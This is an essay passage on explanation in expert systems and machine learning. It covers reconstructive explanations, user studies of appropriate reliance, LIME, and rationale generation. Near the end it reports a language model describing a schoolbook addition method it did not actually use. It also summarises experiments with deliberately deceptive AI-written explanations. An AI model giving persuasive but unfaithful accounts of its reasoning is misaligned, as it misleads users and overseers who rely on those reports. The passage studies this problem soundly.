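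The Explainable Expert Systems project, on which Swartout, Moore and Paris all worked, developed this idea further. One of its programs advises people on improving the style of code written in the language Lisp. If the user wants code that is easier to maintain, the program may suggest replacing the command SETQ with SETF. An ordinary expert system could contain that advice as a bare rule. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, describes how the project's system derives it instead:

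- The domain model states that SETQ assigns values to simple variables, while SETF can assign them to a wider class called generalized variables. It also defines a change as improving maintainability if the new command has a more general use than the old one.
- A general plan states that to improve some characteristic of a program, one should apply changes that improve that characteristic.
- A component called the program writer recognizes maintainability as one such characteristic, so it replaces the general goal with the narrower one of applying changes that improve maintainability. When no plan fits a goal, it tries to restate the goal in an equivalent form that some plan does fit.

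The program writer records each of these steps. Paris concedes that some readers may disagree that SETF makes code easier to maintain, and considers this a good reason to show them the rationale. A programmer who sees the rationale can accept that SETF is more general but still deny that more general commands are easier to maintain.

According to Neches, Swartout and Moore, in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, a system is hard to maintain as well as to explain if there is no record of the knowledge and reasoning behind its design.

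This kind of faithfulness does not extend to anything the automatic programmer did not write, such as the crankshaft designs that KONUS explained. Paris calls it a daunting task to capture the complete rationale behind a system, and the project team recorded only the parts they considered important for good explanations.

A faithful reason can also be false. If the domain model reversed the effect of potassium, the program would reduce the dose for the wrong patients and give their doctors the false reason it had used.

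### Reasoning in a way that people can follow

Another way to keep explanations faithful is to change the reasoning. *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy to Facilitate the Explanation*, published by Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues in 1986, takes this approach with PATHFINDER, an expert system for diagnosing lymph node diseases. PATHFINDER's strategy was to optimize the information it obtained, and the researchers found advice based on such reasoning difficult to justify. They used a problem-solving hierarchy to control the strategy's complexity so that the program could explain it. PATHFINDER had to justify its questions as well as its diagnoses, and *Diagnostic Strategies in the Hypothesis-Directed PATHFINDER System*, by the same group, describes methods for choosing what to ask the pathologist and for justifying the choice.

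An invented example shows why the best question can be hard to explain, and what it costs to avoid it. A patient has one of eight equally likely diseases, six infections and two cancers. The program can choose between two tests:

| Test | How it divides the diseases | Average number of tests needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Three infections and a cancer against three infections and a cancer | 3 |
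| By type | Six infections against two cancers | 3.25 |

The averages assume that every test gives a clear answer and that later tests can divide the remaining diseases as evenly as possible. The mixed test is the better first choice because it always halves the list, but the doctor would see no medical point in how it groups the diseases. The second test has an obvious purpose because it shows whether the patient has an infection or a cancer. A program that can only choose tests like the second can give its real reason for each one, but it needs an extra quarter of a test on average.

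A designer who restricts a strategy of this kind will probably make it less effective, though how much less depends on the case. At each step, the best question on a shortened list can't be more informative than the best one on the full list.

Wick suggested keeping the complicated strategy and substituting a simpler one in the explanation. The program would then order the mixed test but describe an investigation that starts by separating infections from cancers. This saves the quarter of a test, but the explanation no longer describes the patient's actual investigation. A doctor who compared the explanation with the test ordered might notice the mismatch.

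### Kühn and Birk's reply

Kühn and Birk accept the objection on behalf of developers, who need the trace to check the planner. They argue that the end user mainly needs a truthful assessment of how good the proposed solution is. To make the point more precise, they distinguish three solutions:

- SO is the optimal solution, the one that works best in practice.
- SP is the solution that the problem solver proposes.
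- SE is the solution for which the explanation tool has the most convincing arguments.

Ideally, SP, SE and SO are the same. If SP is far from SO, the problem solver misleads the user, and if SE is far from SO, the explanation tool does. Kühn and Birk think the distance between SP and SE matters less to the user than how far each is from SO. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the planner used the rule about cast iron, as long as the rule is a good guide to the best speed.

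They also expect SE to be better than SP. A planner has to produce a whole plan and may have to ignore some relevant knowledge to finish. RIETO looks at one feature at a time and can use all the relevant knowledge in the knowledge base. They consider trace-based explanations always biased towards SP.

The user never sees SO, only SP and, at best, SE, so he can only compare those two. If the planner proposes a cutting speed of 500 and RIETO's arguments favour 580, at least one of them must be 40 or more away from the optimum, wherever the optimum is. The user can therefore tell from a disagreement that something is wrong, but he can't conclude from agreement that both are right, because both figures could be 500 when the best speed is 700.

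Agreement is especially weak evidence when the planner and RIETO share a mistake, which can happen because they use the same knowledge base. Suppose someone typed a speed limit of 600 for cast iron where the textbook has 900. The planner keeps the speed below 600, and RIETO finds a rule that supports that speed. SP and SE then agree on a speed that is too low, and the user gets an argument for it that cites a respectable textbook.

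In the reply, Kühn and Birk also write that a tool that suggests the better solution SE, instead of blindly supporting SP, will probably be more useful than a trace. RIETO is less critical than that. When someone asks "why 500?", it doesn't work out SE, and its solution-consistency criterion favours the planned value. To get the opposing arguments, the user has to know to ask "why not?" or "info?".

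Looking at one feature at a time can also give worse results. The rules might favour a high speed and, separately, a deep cut, while the lathe's motor is too weak for both at once. A planner that considered the whole job could have chosen the lower speed for that reason. RIETO's preferred speed would then be worse than the planner's, even if every rule behind it was correct.

There is also some evidence that end users want to know how a program reached its result. In spring 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run an earlier version of the digitalis program and say their questions aloud. Some wanted justifications. One asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and learned that the patient was due to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. But another asked how the program had calculated its target for the amount of digitalis in the body, which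 was lower than expected. Swartout did not formally analyse the trials, so they don't show how often doctors ask about methods. He also notes that a doctor may ask a human consultant whether he considered a particular factor. RIETO can show whether a factor *should* matter, but not whether the planner considered it.

The reply's main weakness is that it doesn't address future cases. Swartout observed that expert systems use rules of thumb that can fail in unusual cases, and that their expertise is often narrow. He thought explanations could help users notice when they were using a system beyond its expertise. The machinist would need to know that the lathe planner copies speeds from old plans to notice this, and RIETO's answer about cast iron suggests that it doesn't copy them.

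RIETO could still catch the bad speed for the steel part, because it would find that 500 exceeds the limit of 400 and report that it could not justify the figure. But the machinist would have to ask about that speed. Kühn and Birk's drive shaft has seven cuts with four items each, so he could ask 28 questions about one plan, and after a few good explanations he has little reason to ask them all.

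### When support is evidence

Kühn and Birk call increasing the user's confidence in the proposed solution the primary purpose of their tool. Whether an explanation should increase it depends on how often the explainer would have found support for a wrong answer. Suppose a fraction *p* of the system's answers are right. The explainer finds support for right answers at a rate *a* and for wrong answers at a rate *b*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an answer is right, given that the explainer found support for it, is

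P(right given support) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The figures in the table are invented for illustration, and only *b* changes. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right, so *p* is 0.8. The explainer finds support for 760 of those 800, so *a* is 0.95.

| Rate of support for wrong answers (b) | Wrong answers with support | P(right given support) | P(right given no support) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
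| 0.60 | 120 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the explanation is very informative. A user who was 80 per cent confident in the answer before reading the explanation should now be 97 per cent confident, and should be deeply suspicious of any answer that the explainer can't support. In the last row, *a* and *b* are equal, and the explanation is no evidence of whether the answer is right, because the explainer can support almost any answer.

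The reader can't tell from a single explanation which row applies. If he assumes the first row applies when the second does, he will expect about 3 per cent of the supported answers to be wrong, when about 14 per cent are.

Rex and RIETO both tend to raise *b*, because Rex's causal knowledge also contains routes to wrong answers and RIETO needs only one rule that favours a planned value.

Shared knowledge raises *b* only for some errors. Suppose half of the 200 wrong answers come from faulty rules that the planner and the explainer both use, and the explainer supports 95 of those 100. The other half come from shortcuts in the planner, and the explainer supports only 10 of those. It supports 105 wrong answers in total, and the probability that a supported answer is right is 0.88. The explainer is a good check on errors from the planner's shortcuts but almost useless against errors from the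 faulty rules.

By the same calculation, the existence of a trace is no evidence that the answer is right, because every answer has a trace, right or wrong, and so *a* and *b* are both 1. A trace is useful only to someone who can read it and recognize a bad step. A reader who knows the subject can inspect a reconstruction in the same way, and may reject an argument that the explainer accepted. The formula leaves this out because it includes only whether the explainer found support, not what the support was.

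The formula doesn't require the explanation to be faithful. A reconstruction with a low *b* is better evidence for an answer than a faithful account that the reader can't assess. But someone has to measure *b* by giving the explainer wrong answers and counting how many it supports. Builders who test their explainer only on answers known to be right will learn only *a*, the less interesting rate. Kühn and Birk report neither rate for RIETO.

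### A report or an argument

Whether a reconstructed explanation is false depends on what it is supposed to be. Wick and Thompson defined an explanation as a description of how an information-processing system operates. By that definition, any step in the explanation that the system never took is an error, which leaves their own method open to the charge of deception.

Kühn and Birk thought the definition was misleading. They drew a diagram analogous to one of Wick and Thompson's, in which a dashed line marks the trace as an optional input. The output is a set of arguments that support or criticize the solution, and these arguments can be sound regardless of what the planner did.

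Wick later described reconstruction as finding plausible connections between observed elements of the reasoning. The resulting explanation is somewhere between a report and an argument, because the observed elements are supposed to be true of the system's run, while the connections only have to be plausible. A reader who sees both in one paragraph can't tell the observed elements from the connections.

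Chandrasekaran (1990), in *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving*, writes that a program can produce the content of an explanation by "introspecting", which means examining a record of its own problem solving, or by "concocting" a justification that doesn't depend on how it made the decision. He cites work by Wick and colleagues as one approach to concocting. He considers concocted explanations necessary when the system has no record of its reasoning, or when the record would be unnecessary or incomprehensible to the user. He compares them to a mathematical proof, which can persuade people that a theorem is true without showing how the mathematician discovered it.

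The comparison with proofs works for mathematicians because they know that a proof doesn't record how the result was found. Users of expert systems had no such convention. Their experience gave them reason to read an explanation as a record of the system's reasoning, since MYCIN's WHY command had always described what the program was doing. Chandrasekaran himself lists helping users understand how the system reached its conclusions as a separate purpose of explanation from convincing them that the conclusions are reasonable.

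The difference can come down to a few words. Both sentences in this invented example use the same rule about cast iron:

| Wording | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "The planner chose 500 because this part is cast iron, which needs a speed below 600." | The planner took the material into account and applied the limit |
| "A speed of 500 is acceptable because this part is cast iron, which needs a speed below 600." | The part is cast iron, the limit is correct, and nothing else rules out 500 |

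If the planner copied the speed from an old plan, the first sentence is false, but the second may still be a good argument. An explanation that begins "The speed is 500 because..." could mean either, and many readers will probably take it to describe what the planner did.

Southwick describes research on conversation which found that a cooperative speaker tries not to mislead the listener, even with a true answer. If a student asks whether he can drop a computer course and the answer is no, a helpful adviser adds that he can audit it instead. This suggests that a program should likewise change its answer when it has reason to think the answer will mislead the user. RIETO could do this by adding one sentence, such as "The planner may have chosen this speed for a different reason." Wick's substituted strategies would need a similar notice.

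The notice would correct the false belief about the planner, but it would not help with arguments that the explanation leaves out. Southwick also reports that when listeners expect a speaker to mention something if he knows it, they take his silence to mean that it isn't so. A machinist who sees one rule in favour of a speed of 500 will probably assume that the knowledge base contains no rule against it. Everything RIETO showed him was true, but he is wrong if the part belongs to a large lot, because another rule then calls for a speed of at least 700.

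Faithful explanations can mislead in this way too. The system that Moore and Paris describe can have the explicit goal of persuading the user to do something. To persuade a programmer to use SETF, it selects, from the differences between the two commands, the one that relates to maintainability. That difference is real and comes from the system's knowledge. But if SETF had a drawback of some other kind, an explanation planned this way would not mention it.

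### Acting on an answer and refuting it

Southwick judges an explanation by whether the user can act on the system's conclusion or refute it. He warns that some explanations make users feel happy with a conclusion without giving them the information they need to reject it. Users have to understand the conclusion well enough to take responsibility for what they do with it.

The test doesn't require faithfulness, and a faithful explanation can fail it. MYCIN's tetracycline rule was exactly what the program used, but a doctor who read it could only obey or disobey it. RIETO's answer to "why not 750?" does much better because it gives the machinist arguments on both sides, though he still doesn't know how the planner chose 500.

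An explanation can give a reader enough information to act on a conclusion but not enough to refute it. The homeowner with the damp wall knew to dig the soil away from the brick, but he could not have challenged the diagnosis without hearing about the rival one. That matters little when the remedy is an afternoon's digging, but if the program had recommended replacing the damp-proof course, he would have needed to know about the flowerbed before he paid a builder.

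Faithfulness also matters to the end user when refuting a conclusion. Suppose the digitalis program recommends a low dose and explains that the patient's potassium is low, but the doctor has a newer blood test that shows normal potassium. If low potassium was the program's only reason for reducing the dose, the doctor can disregard the reduction, because the program would not have made it with the new result.

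Now suppose that a separate explainer supplied the potassium as a plausible reason, but the program had actually reduced the dose because the patient was due to have surgery. The doctor's objection to the explanation is just as good as before, but the surgery is still a reason for caution. If he raises the dose because he has refuted the argument about potassium, he may poison the patient.

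## Do such explanations help people judge an answer?

An explanation can affect its reader in three ways, which studies often treat as one. It may make a doctor more willing to accept the program's advice. It may help the doctor understand the program well enough to predict what it would recommend for another patient. Or it may help the doctor tell good advice from bad, and accept advice only when it is right. Researchers call this last outcome *appropriate reliance* and call following wrong advice *overreliance*.

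Greater acceptance of the advice helps the patient when the advice is right and harms him when it is wrong. A study that measures only acceptance therefore can't show whether the explanation helped.

### Doctors and auditors

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands of a program that gave medical advice, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The physicians rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, and never making a wrong diagnosis second lowest, at −0.45.

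These two ratings are consistent, because someone has to catch any mistakes the program makes, and an explanation might help. But Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms, and a persuasive justification of a wrong diagnosis makes the mistake harder to catch. They also didn't ask the physicians whether the explanation should report the program's reasoning or only argue for its answer. The physicians cared less about whether the program simulated their own way of thinking (0.64), which is compatible with Wick and Thompson's approach.

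The sample was not typical of the profession. Of the 146 doctors, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a group of 149 doctors at or near Stanford, of whom 41 per cent replied. Teach and Shortliffe concede that they can't generalize with certainty to physicians across the country, but write on the next page that they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. They also recorded what doctors said they wanted, and didn't have any of them judge a diagnosis with an explanation attached.

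In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995), 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system with trace, justification and strategy explanations. The explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

Those three kinds of explanation match the first three ideas in Wick's history of the field. The experiment did not test the fourth, reconstructive explanation. The auditors' preference for justifications supports part of the case for a reconstructive explainer, which mostly produces them. But XPLAIN also produced justifications, and it took them from the reasons behind the program. The preference therefore doesn't show that separating justifications from the system's reasoning helps anyone.

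Ye and Johnson measured changes in belief. They expected similar results in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences, and are hard to verify. Acceptance is an especially poor measure of success in those fields, because an auditor who accepts a wrong conclusion may never find out.

### When the program is better than the reader

To measure appropriate reliance, an experimenter has to include some wrong advice and count how often people follow it. An overall accuracy score can hide whether people relied on the program appropriately. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed experiments in which explanations had made people more accurate. In each one, the program alone was more accurate than the person using it. For example, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75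 per cent with the program's help, but the program alone was right 87 per cent of the time. In such a task, even an empty explanation will improve people's scores if it makes them agree with the program more often.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the program were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers and screened some out. The rest judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test that requires logic but no specialist knowledge. The program was right about 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. One group for each task worked without the program. The other groups saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and some of these groups also saw an explanation.

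People who saw only the program's recommendation and confidence figure did better on all three tasks than either the program or people working alone. On beer reviews, they scored 89 per cent, compared with 84 for the program and 82 for people alone. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve their scores on any task. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

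The LSAT explanations resembled reconstructions, because one of the researchers wrote them with the help of a test preparation book and did not draw on how the program had chosen its answer. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that appeared to have influenced the program most, but one group saw passages that a researcher had picked as the most convincing. This is a rare direct comparison between explanations derived from a program and explanations made separately from it. People were not significantly more accurate with the researcher's passages, but on beer reviews, 70 per cent of this group found the program's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the confidence figure.

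### Good reasons for wrong answers

Newer experiments use explanations written by *large language models*, programs such as the one behind ChatGPT that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. These models usually give reasons without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta before giving their own. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with links to sources.

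Kim and colleagues got the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend and asking why it was correct. ChatGPT's task was therefore much like that of Rex, which also received a conclusion and built a case for it. They say the explanations were similar to what ChatGPT wrote when they asked it the question without giving an answer.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Rating of the justification, right answers (1–7) | Rating of the justification, wrong answers (1–7) |
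|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

The first row looks odd because the researchers picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible. Participants had little knowledge of their own to check an explanation against.

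Without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. The researchers don't report a significant difference between the two increases, though the larger one for right answers might suggest slightly better judgement. People who read explanations still agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones.

An overall score can mislead. If the same rates held for other mixtures of right and wrong answers, explanations would make readers more accurate overall whenever the model was right more than about 30 per cent of the time. With a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, explanations would raise readers' accuracy from 63 to 72 per cent, but a reader who agreed with every answer would score 90 per cent.

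Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how far a false explanation can shift someone's belief. In their experiment, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw a verdict from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason. The researchers produced the reasons by having GPT-3, an early language model, complete "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...", whichever they needed. The feedback contained no links.

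Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Accurate verdicts made people's beliefs more accurate, with or without explanations.

The deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than the honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. The difference may also arise because the researchers measured how far a rating moved in either direction, and someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true has more room to move down than up.

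*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were, if anything, more likely to believe a false one when it came with a deceptive explanation. The study did not test what these people knew. It also includes about 600 people who rated trivia, and one of the sample trivia items is mislabeled. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are orange, so if the experiment used that item, anyone who believed the "deceptive" explanation was right. The results for headlines don't depend on this item.

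### A hundred words or nine

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied whether longer explanations help people judge an answer. Across their experiments, 301 people estimated the probability that a language model's answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice items from school and professional subjects or trivia. The model chose its answer first and wrote the explanation in response to a second request. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to check the explanation.

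The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a reader was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

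In a further experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of different lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. The longest typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging it. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the short ones.

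Explanations did help when the confidence they expressed matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by reanalyzing only the cases in their data where the two happened to agree, for example where an unsure model had written "I am not sure". In those cases people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations. The improvement came from the accurate report of the model's confidence, and the arguments around it contributed very little, although people found them convincing.

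People can recognize that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. On the multiple-choice questions, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make people's own answers more accurate. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, but they would have been right 39 per cent of the time if they had kept its answer.

### What the reader could check

Explanations did sometimes help people reject a wrong answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Readers could spot the contradiction by comparing the numbers, without knowing any geography. People followed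 wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. However, the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and only three questions had them.

Readers also noticed some gaps in an argument. Danry and colleagues sorted their explanations by whether the reason, if true, would prove the verdict. In one explanation, the reason given for a television channel's plan to expand was that it supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both could be true of a channel with no such plan. Readers' belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when a deceptive explanation had such a gap than when it did not. The difference for true headlines was not significant.

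Sources let readers check an answer against something other than its explanation. In the experiment with Theta, links without an explanation cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent, although people opened them only about 28 per cent of the time. Forty-five participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when the links contradicted it. When Theta also gave an explanation, people clicked slightly less, and agreement with wrong answers rose to 76.9 per cent. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every system's links.

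RIETO's Source button could help a machinist in a similar way, because he could open the textbook and catch a mistyped speed limit.

The book reviews in the study by Bansal and colleagues were another exception. When the program misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation of its recommendation did about 5 per cent better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone had judged most of these reviews correctly, so the researchers suggest that participants spotted the program's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. People judging the beer reviews could also read the reviews themselves, yet they did worse with explanations, so having the evidence in view was not enough.

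In these exceptions, contradictions and gaps in the explanations warned readers that the answers were wrong. A reconstructive explainer would tend to remove such warnings because it searches for a coherent account. A better explainer would have left out the population figures for the Brazil question, and fewer people would have noticed that the answer was wrong. Removing the warnings is safe only if the explainer seldom finds support for wrong answers.

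### Arguing for the other answer

Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that argued for two answers, much as RIETO did when a user asked "why not 750?". An explanation might highlight a review's most positive passage in one colour and its most negative in another. In a pilot study on beer reviews, people followed wrong recommendations less when they saw these explanations than when they saw only the case for the recommended answer.

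For the main study, the researchers added a version that argued for the second answer only when the program's confidence was below a set threshold. The program made eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews, seven of them below that threshold. People agreed with the program less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers think that people may still have had trouble finding the right answer once they became suspicious, and that they also had to catch the program's confident mistakes.

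Other designs make readers do some of the thinking first. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing healthy food in which people had only limited access to a program's recommendations. They were less likely to rely too heavily on the program, but they found the process more demanding. In another experiment, a program turned the relevant information into a question for the reader. People spotted flawed statements better this way than with direct explanations from a program that was always right.

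### Feeling satisfied and understanding

The ratings in the Theta table come closest to measuring understanding, but they measure only how good a justification seemed. People rated explanations 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Without an explanation or sources, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question for 71 per cent of the right answers and 65 per cent of the wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28 per cent. This is a problem for a tool like RIETO, which often reveals the arguments against a plan only if the user asks again.

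A real test of understanding would be whether the reader can predict what the program will do in a new case, or name a fact that would change its answer. But Bansal and colleagues warn that how well people predict a program can be a misleading guide to how well they will decide with its help. For example, a machinist who knows that the planner copies its speeds from old plans can predict the next speed well but can't tell whether a speed of 500 is safe for cast iron.

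## How did the same problem return with machine-learned models?

A critic could check an expert system's reconstructed explanation line by line. In the damp wall case, a critic could see from the program's four rules that the white crust had played no part in the diagnosis. Most machine-learned models don't allow this kind of check, because they have neither a trace that people can read nor knowledge written in terms people understand.

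A machine-learned model gets its behaviour from examples instead of from an expert's rules. In a *neural network*, the kind of model behind today's language models, training adjusts a huge set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. The network then turns each new input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. An engineer can record all of this arithmetic, so in a sense the network has a complete trace, but the record is almost useless to a reader. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, says that a model performs billions of computations for every word, and that its developers don't understand how it does most of what it does.

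Reconstruction was one of several options for designers of expert systems. It became the usual way to explain neural networks but was much harder to check, because nobody could look up which facts the model had used.

### A simple model fitted around one answer

One way to explain an unreadable model is to build a simpler model that imitates it, called a *surrogate*, and read that instead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a prominent method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME never looks inside the original model. It feeds the model altered copies of an input, notes the outputs, and fits a surrogate to them. For an input x, it looks for the surrogate

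ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ],

where "argmin" means the g that makes the sum in brackets as small as possible. The terms are:

- f is the original model. If it sorts inputs into classes, f(x) is the probability it gives to one class.
- G is a family of models that a person could read, such as linear models, and g is one member of it.
- πₓ gives more weight to altered copies that are closer to x.
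- L measures how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood of x. A low L means high *local fidelity*.
- Ω(g) measures how complex g is, for example by the number of words it uses.

A surrogate with hundreds of words might imitate the model better, but no one could take it in, so LIME trades some fidelity for simplicity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use a linear surrogate, which adds up a weight for each word present. They set Ω to zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and to infinity if it uses more, which makes K a strict limit. The other term is

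L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here z is an altered copy, z′ records which words it keeps, and D is its distance from the original. σ determines how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance.

Suppose a model judges whether reviews are positive, and someone asks about the two-word review "not bad". The figures are invented.

| Words kept | Model's probability of "positive" | Surrogate |
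|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| not | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.5 | −0.4 |

If the empty copy has very little weight, the best linear surrogate has an intercept of about −0.4 and adds 0.7 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad". It fits the original and the two nearest copies, but it gives the empty copy a probability of about −0.4, which is impossible. LIME would therefore show both words as pushing the prediction toward positive. With K set to 1, it would keep only "not", and the reader would not learn that the prediction also depended on "bad".

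Calling "bad" a positive word correctly describes the effect of deleting it, though the label sounds wrong. An explainer like Rex, using stored knowledge about English, might have written that "bad" is negative and "not" reverses it. That is a better account of English, but the table gives no evidence that the model works that way.

LIME and Rex therefore depart from the system's computation in different ways. Rex searched for an explanation that made sense in its field, whereas LIME's formula does not favour explanations that make sense. LIME can therefore expose bad reasons for a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity and classified 94 per cent of test posts correctly. The explanation for one post listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do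 with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues used models that people can read. They trained two simple types of model to use no more than ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME found over 90 per cent of them. An engineer could compare Rex's output with an expert system's rules in much the same way. The test measures how many of the real reasons LIME found, but not whether it added false ones. It also can't show how well LIME does on models too complicated to read, which are the ones people need it for.

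The choice of neighbourhood also causes problems. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME* that the surrogate may degenerate when σ approaches zero, although a smaller σ makes LIME concentrate on copies closer to the original and so might be expected to make the explanation more faithful. The formula suggests that this happens because every altered copy then has almost no weight. Only the original review is left, and a surrogate can give "not bad" a score of 0.8 with any mixture of weights for the two words. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes several later versions of LIME that aim for more stable explanations and better local fidelity.

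### Reasons learned from people

LIME is at least designed to match the model's behaviour. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) dropped that aim for a program that played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They wanted the program to explain each move as if a human had made it. They wrote that these explanations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process" but should still give some insight into what the program was doing.

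The researchers asked 12 people to play the game while thinking aloud, which gave them 225 moves with a spoken reason for each. They used these to write a grammar that could produce similar sentences for any situation in the game. They then trained a neural network to translate a situation and a move into such a sentence. The network received the move and the board before and after it, but not the scores the playing program used to compare its options. Two programs that made the same move for different reasons would therefore get the same explanation, as could happen with Rex.

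On three versions of the game, between 69 and 80 per cent of the network's sentences matched the grammar's rule for that situation. Always using the most common rule would have matched at most about 20 per cent. These figures measure how often the network gave a reason like the ones people gave for such moves, not how often the reason was true of the program.

A second study, *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), trained two explainers directly on players' own words. One was given a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, and the other was given the whole board. The researchers had found that a program could learn to play well with only a limited window. An explainer given the whole board can therefore mention a log that the program playing the game never took into account, much as Rex's account of the damp wall mentioned the crust. In their tests,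 people tended to prefer the more detailed explanations.

By then the researchers had replaced "rationalization" with "rationale generation", partly because the old term might suggest making excuses. They also recommended adding other kinds of explanation when someone needs a deeper technical account. They were as open in the paper as Kühn and Birk were about RIETO, but the person watching the game sees only a sentence such as "I moved right to be more centered". Because it is in the first person and gives a motive, it looks like a report of what the program was trying to do.

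### A language model's account of its own addition

Ehsan and colleagues built their explainer as a separate part and knew what it left out. In a language model, the same network produces the answer and the reasons, and the reasons can differ from the computation without anyone choosing to allow it.

Anthropic's researchers found an example in simple arithmetic, using methods they had developed to locate parts of a network that represent recognizable concepts and trace how those parts affect each other. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. To add 36 and 59, the model used several paths at once. One path estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit exactly, and the model combined them to get 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children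 learn at school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch may arise because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance. If so, its explanation comes from something very like the textbook knowledge that Wick wanted his explainer to use. The explanation is a good justification of the answer, since anyone who follows the schoolbook method can confirm that the sum is 95, but it is false as an account of what the model did.

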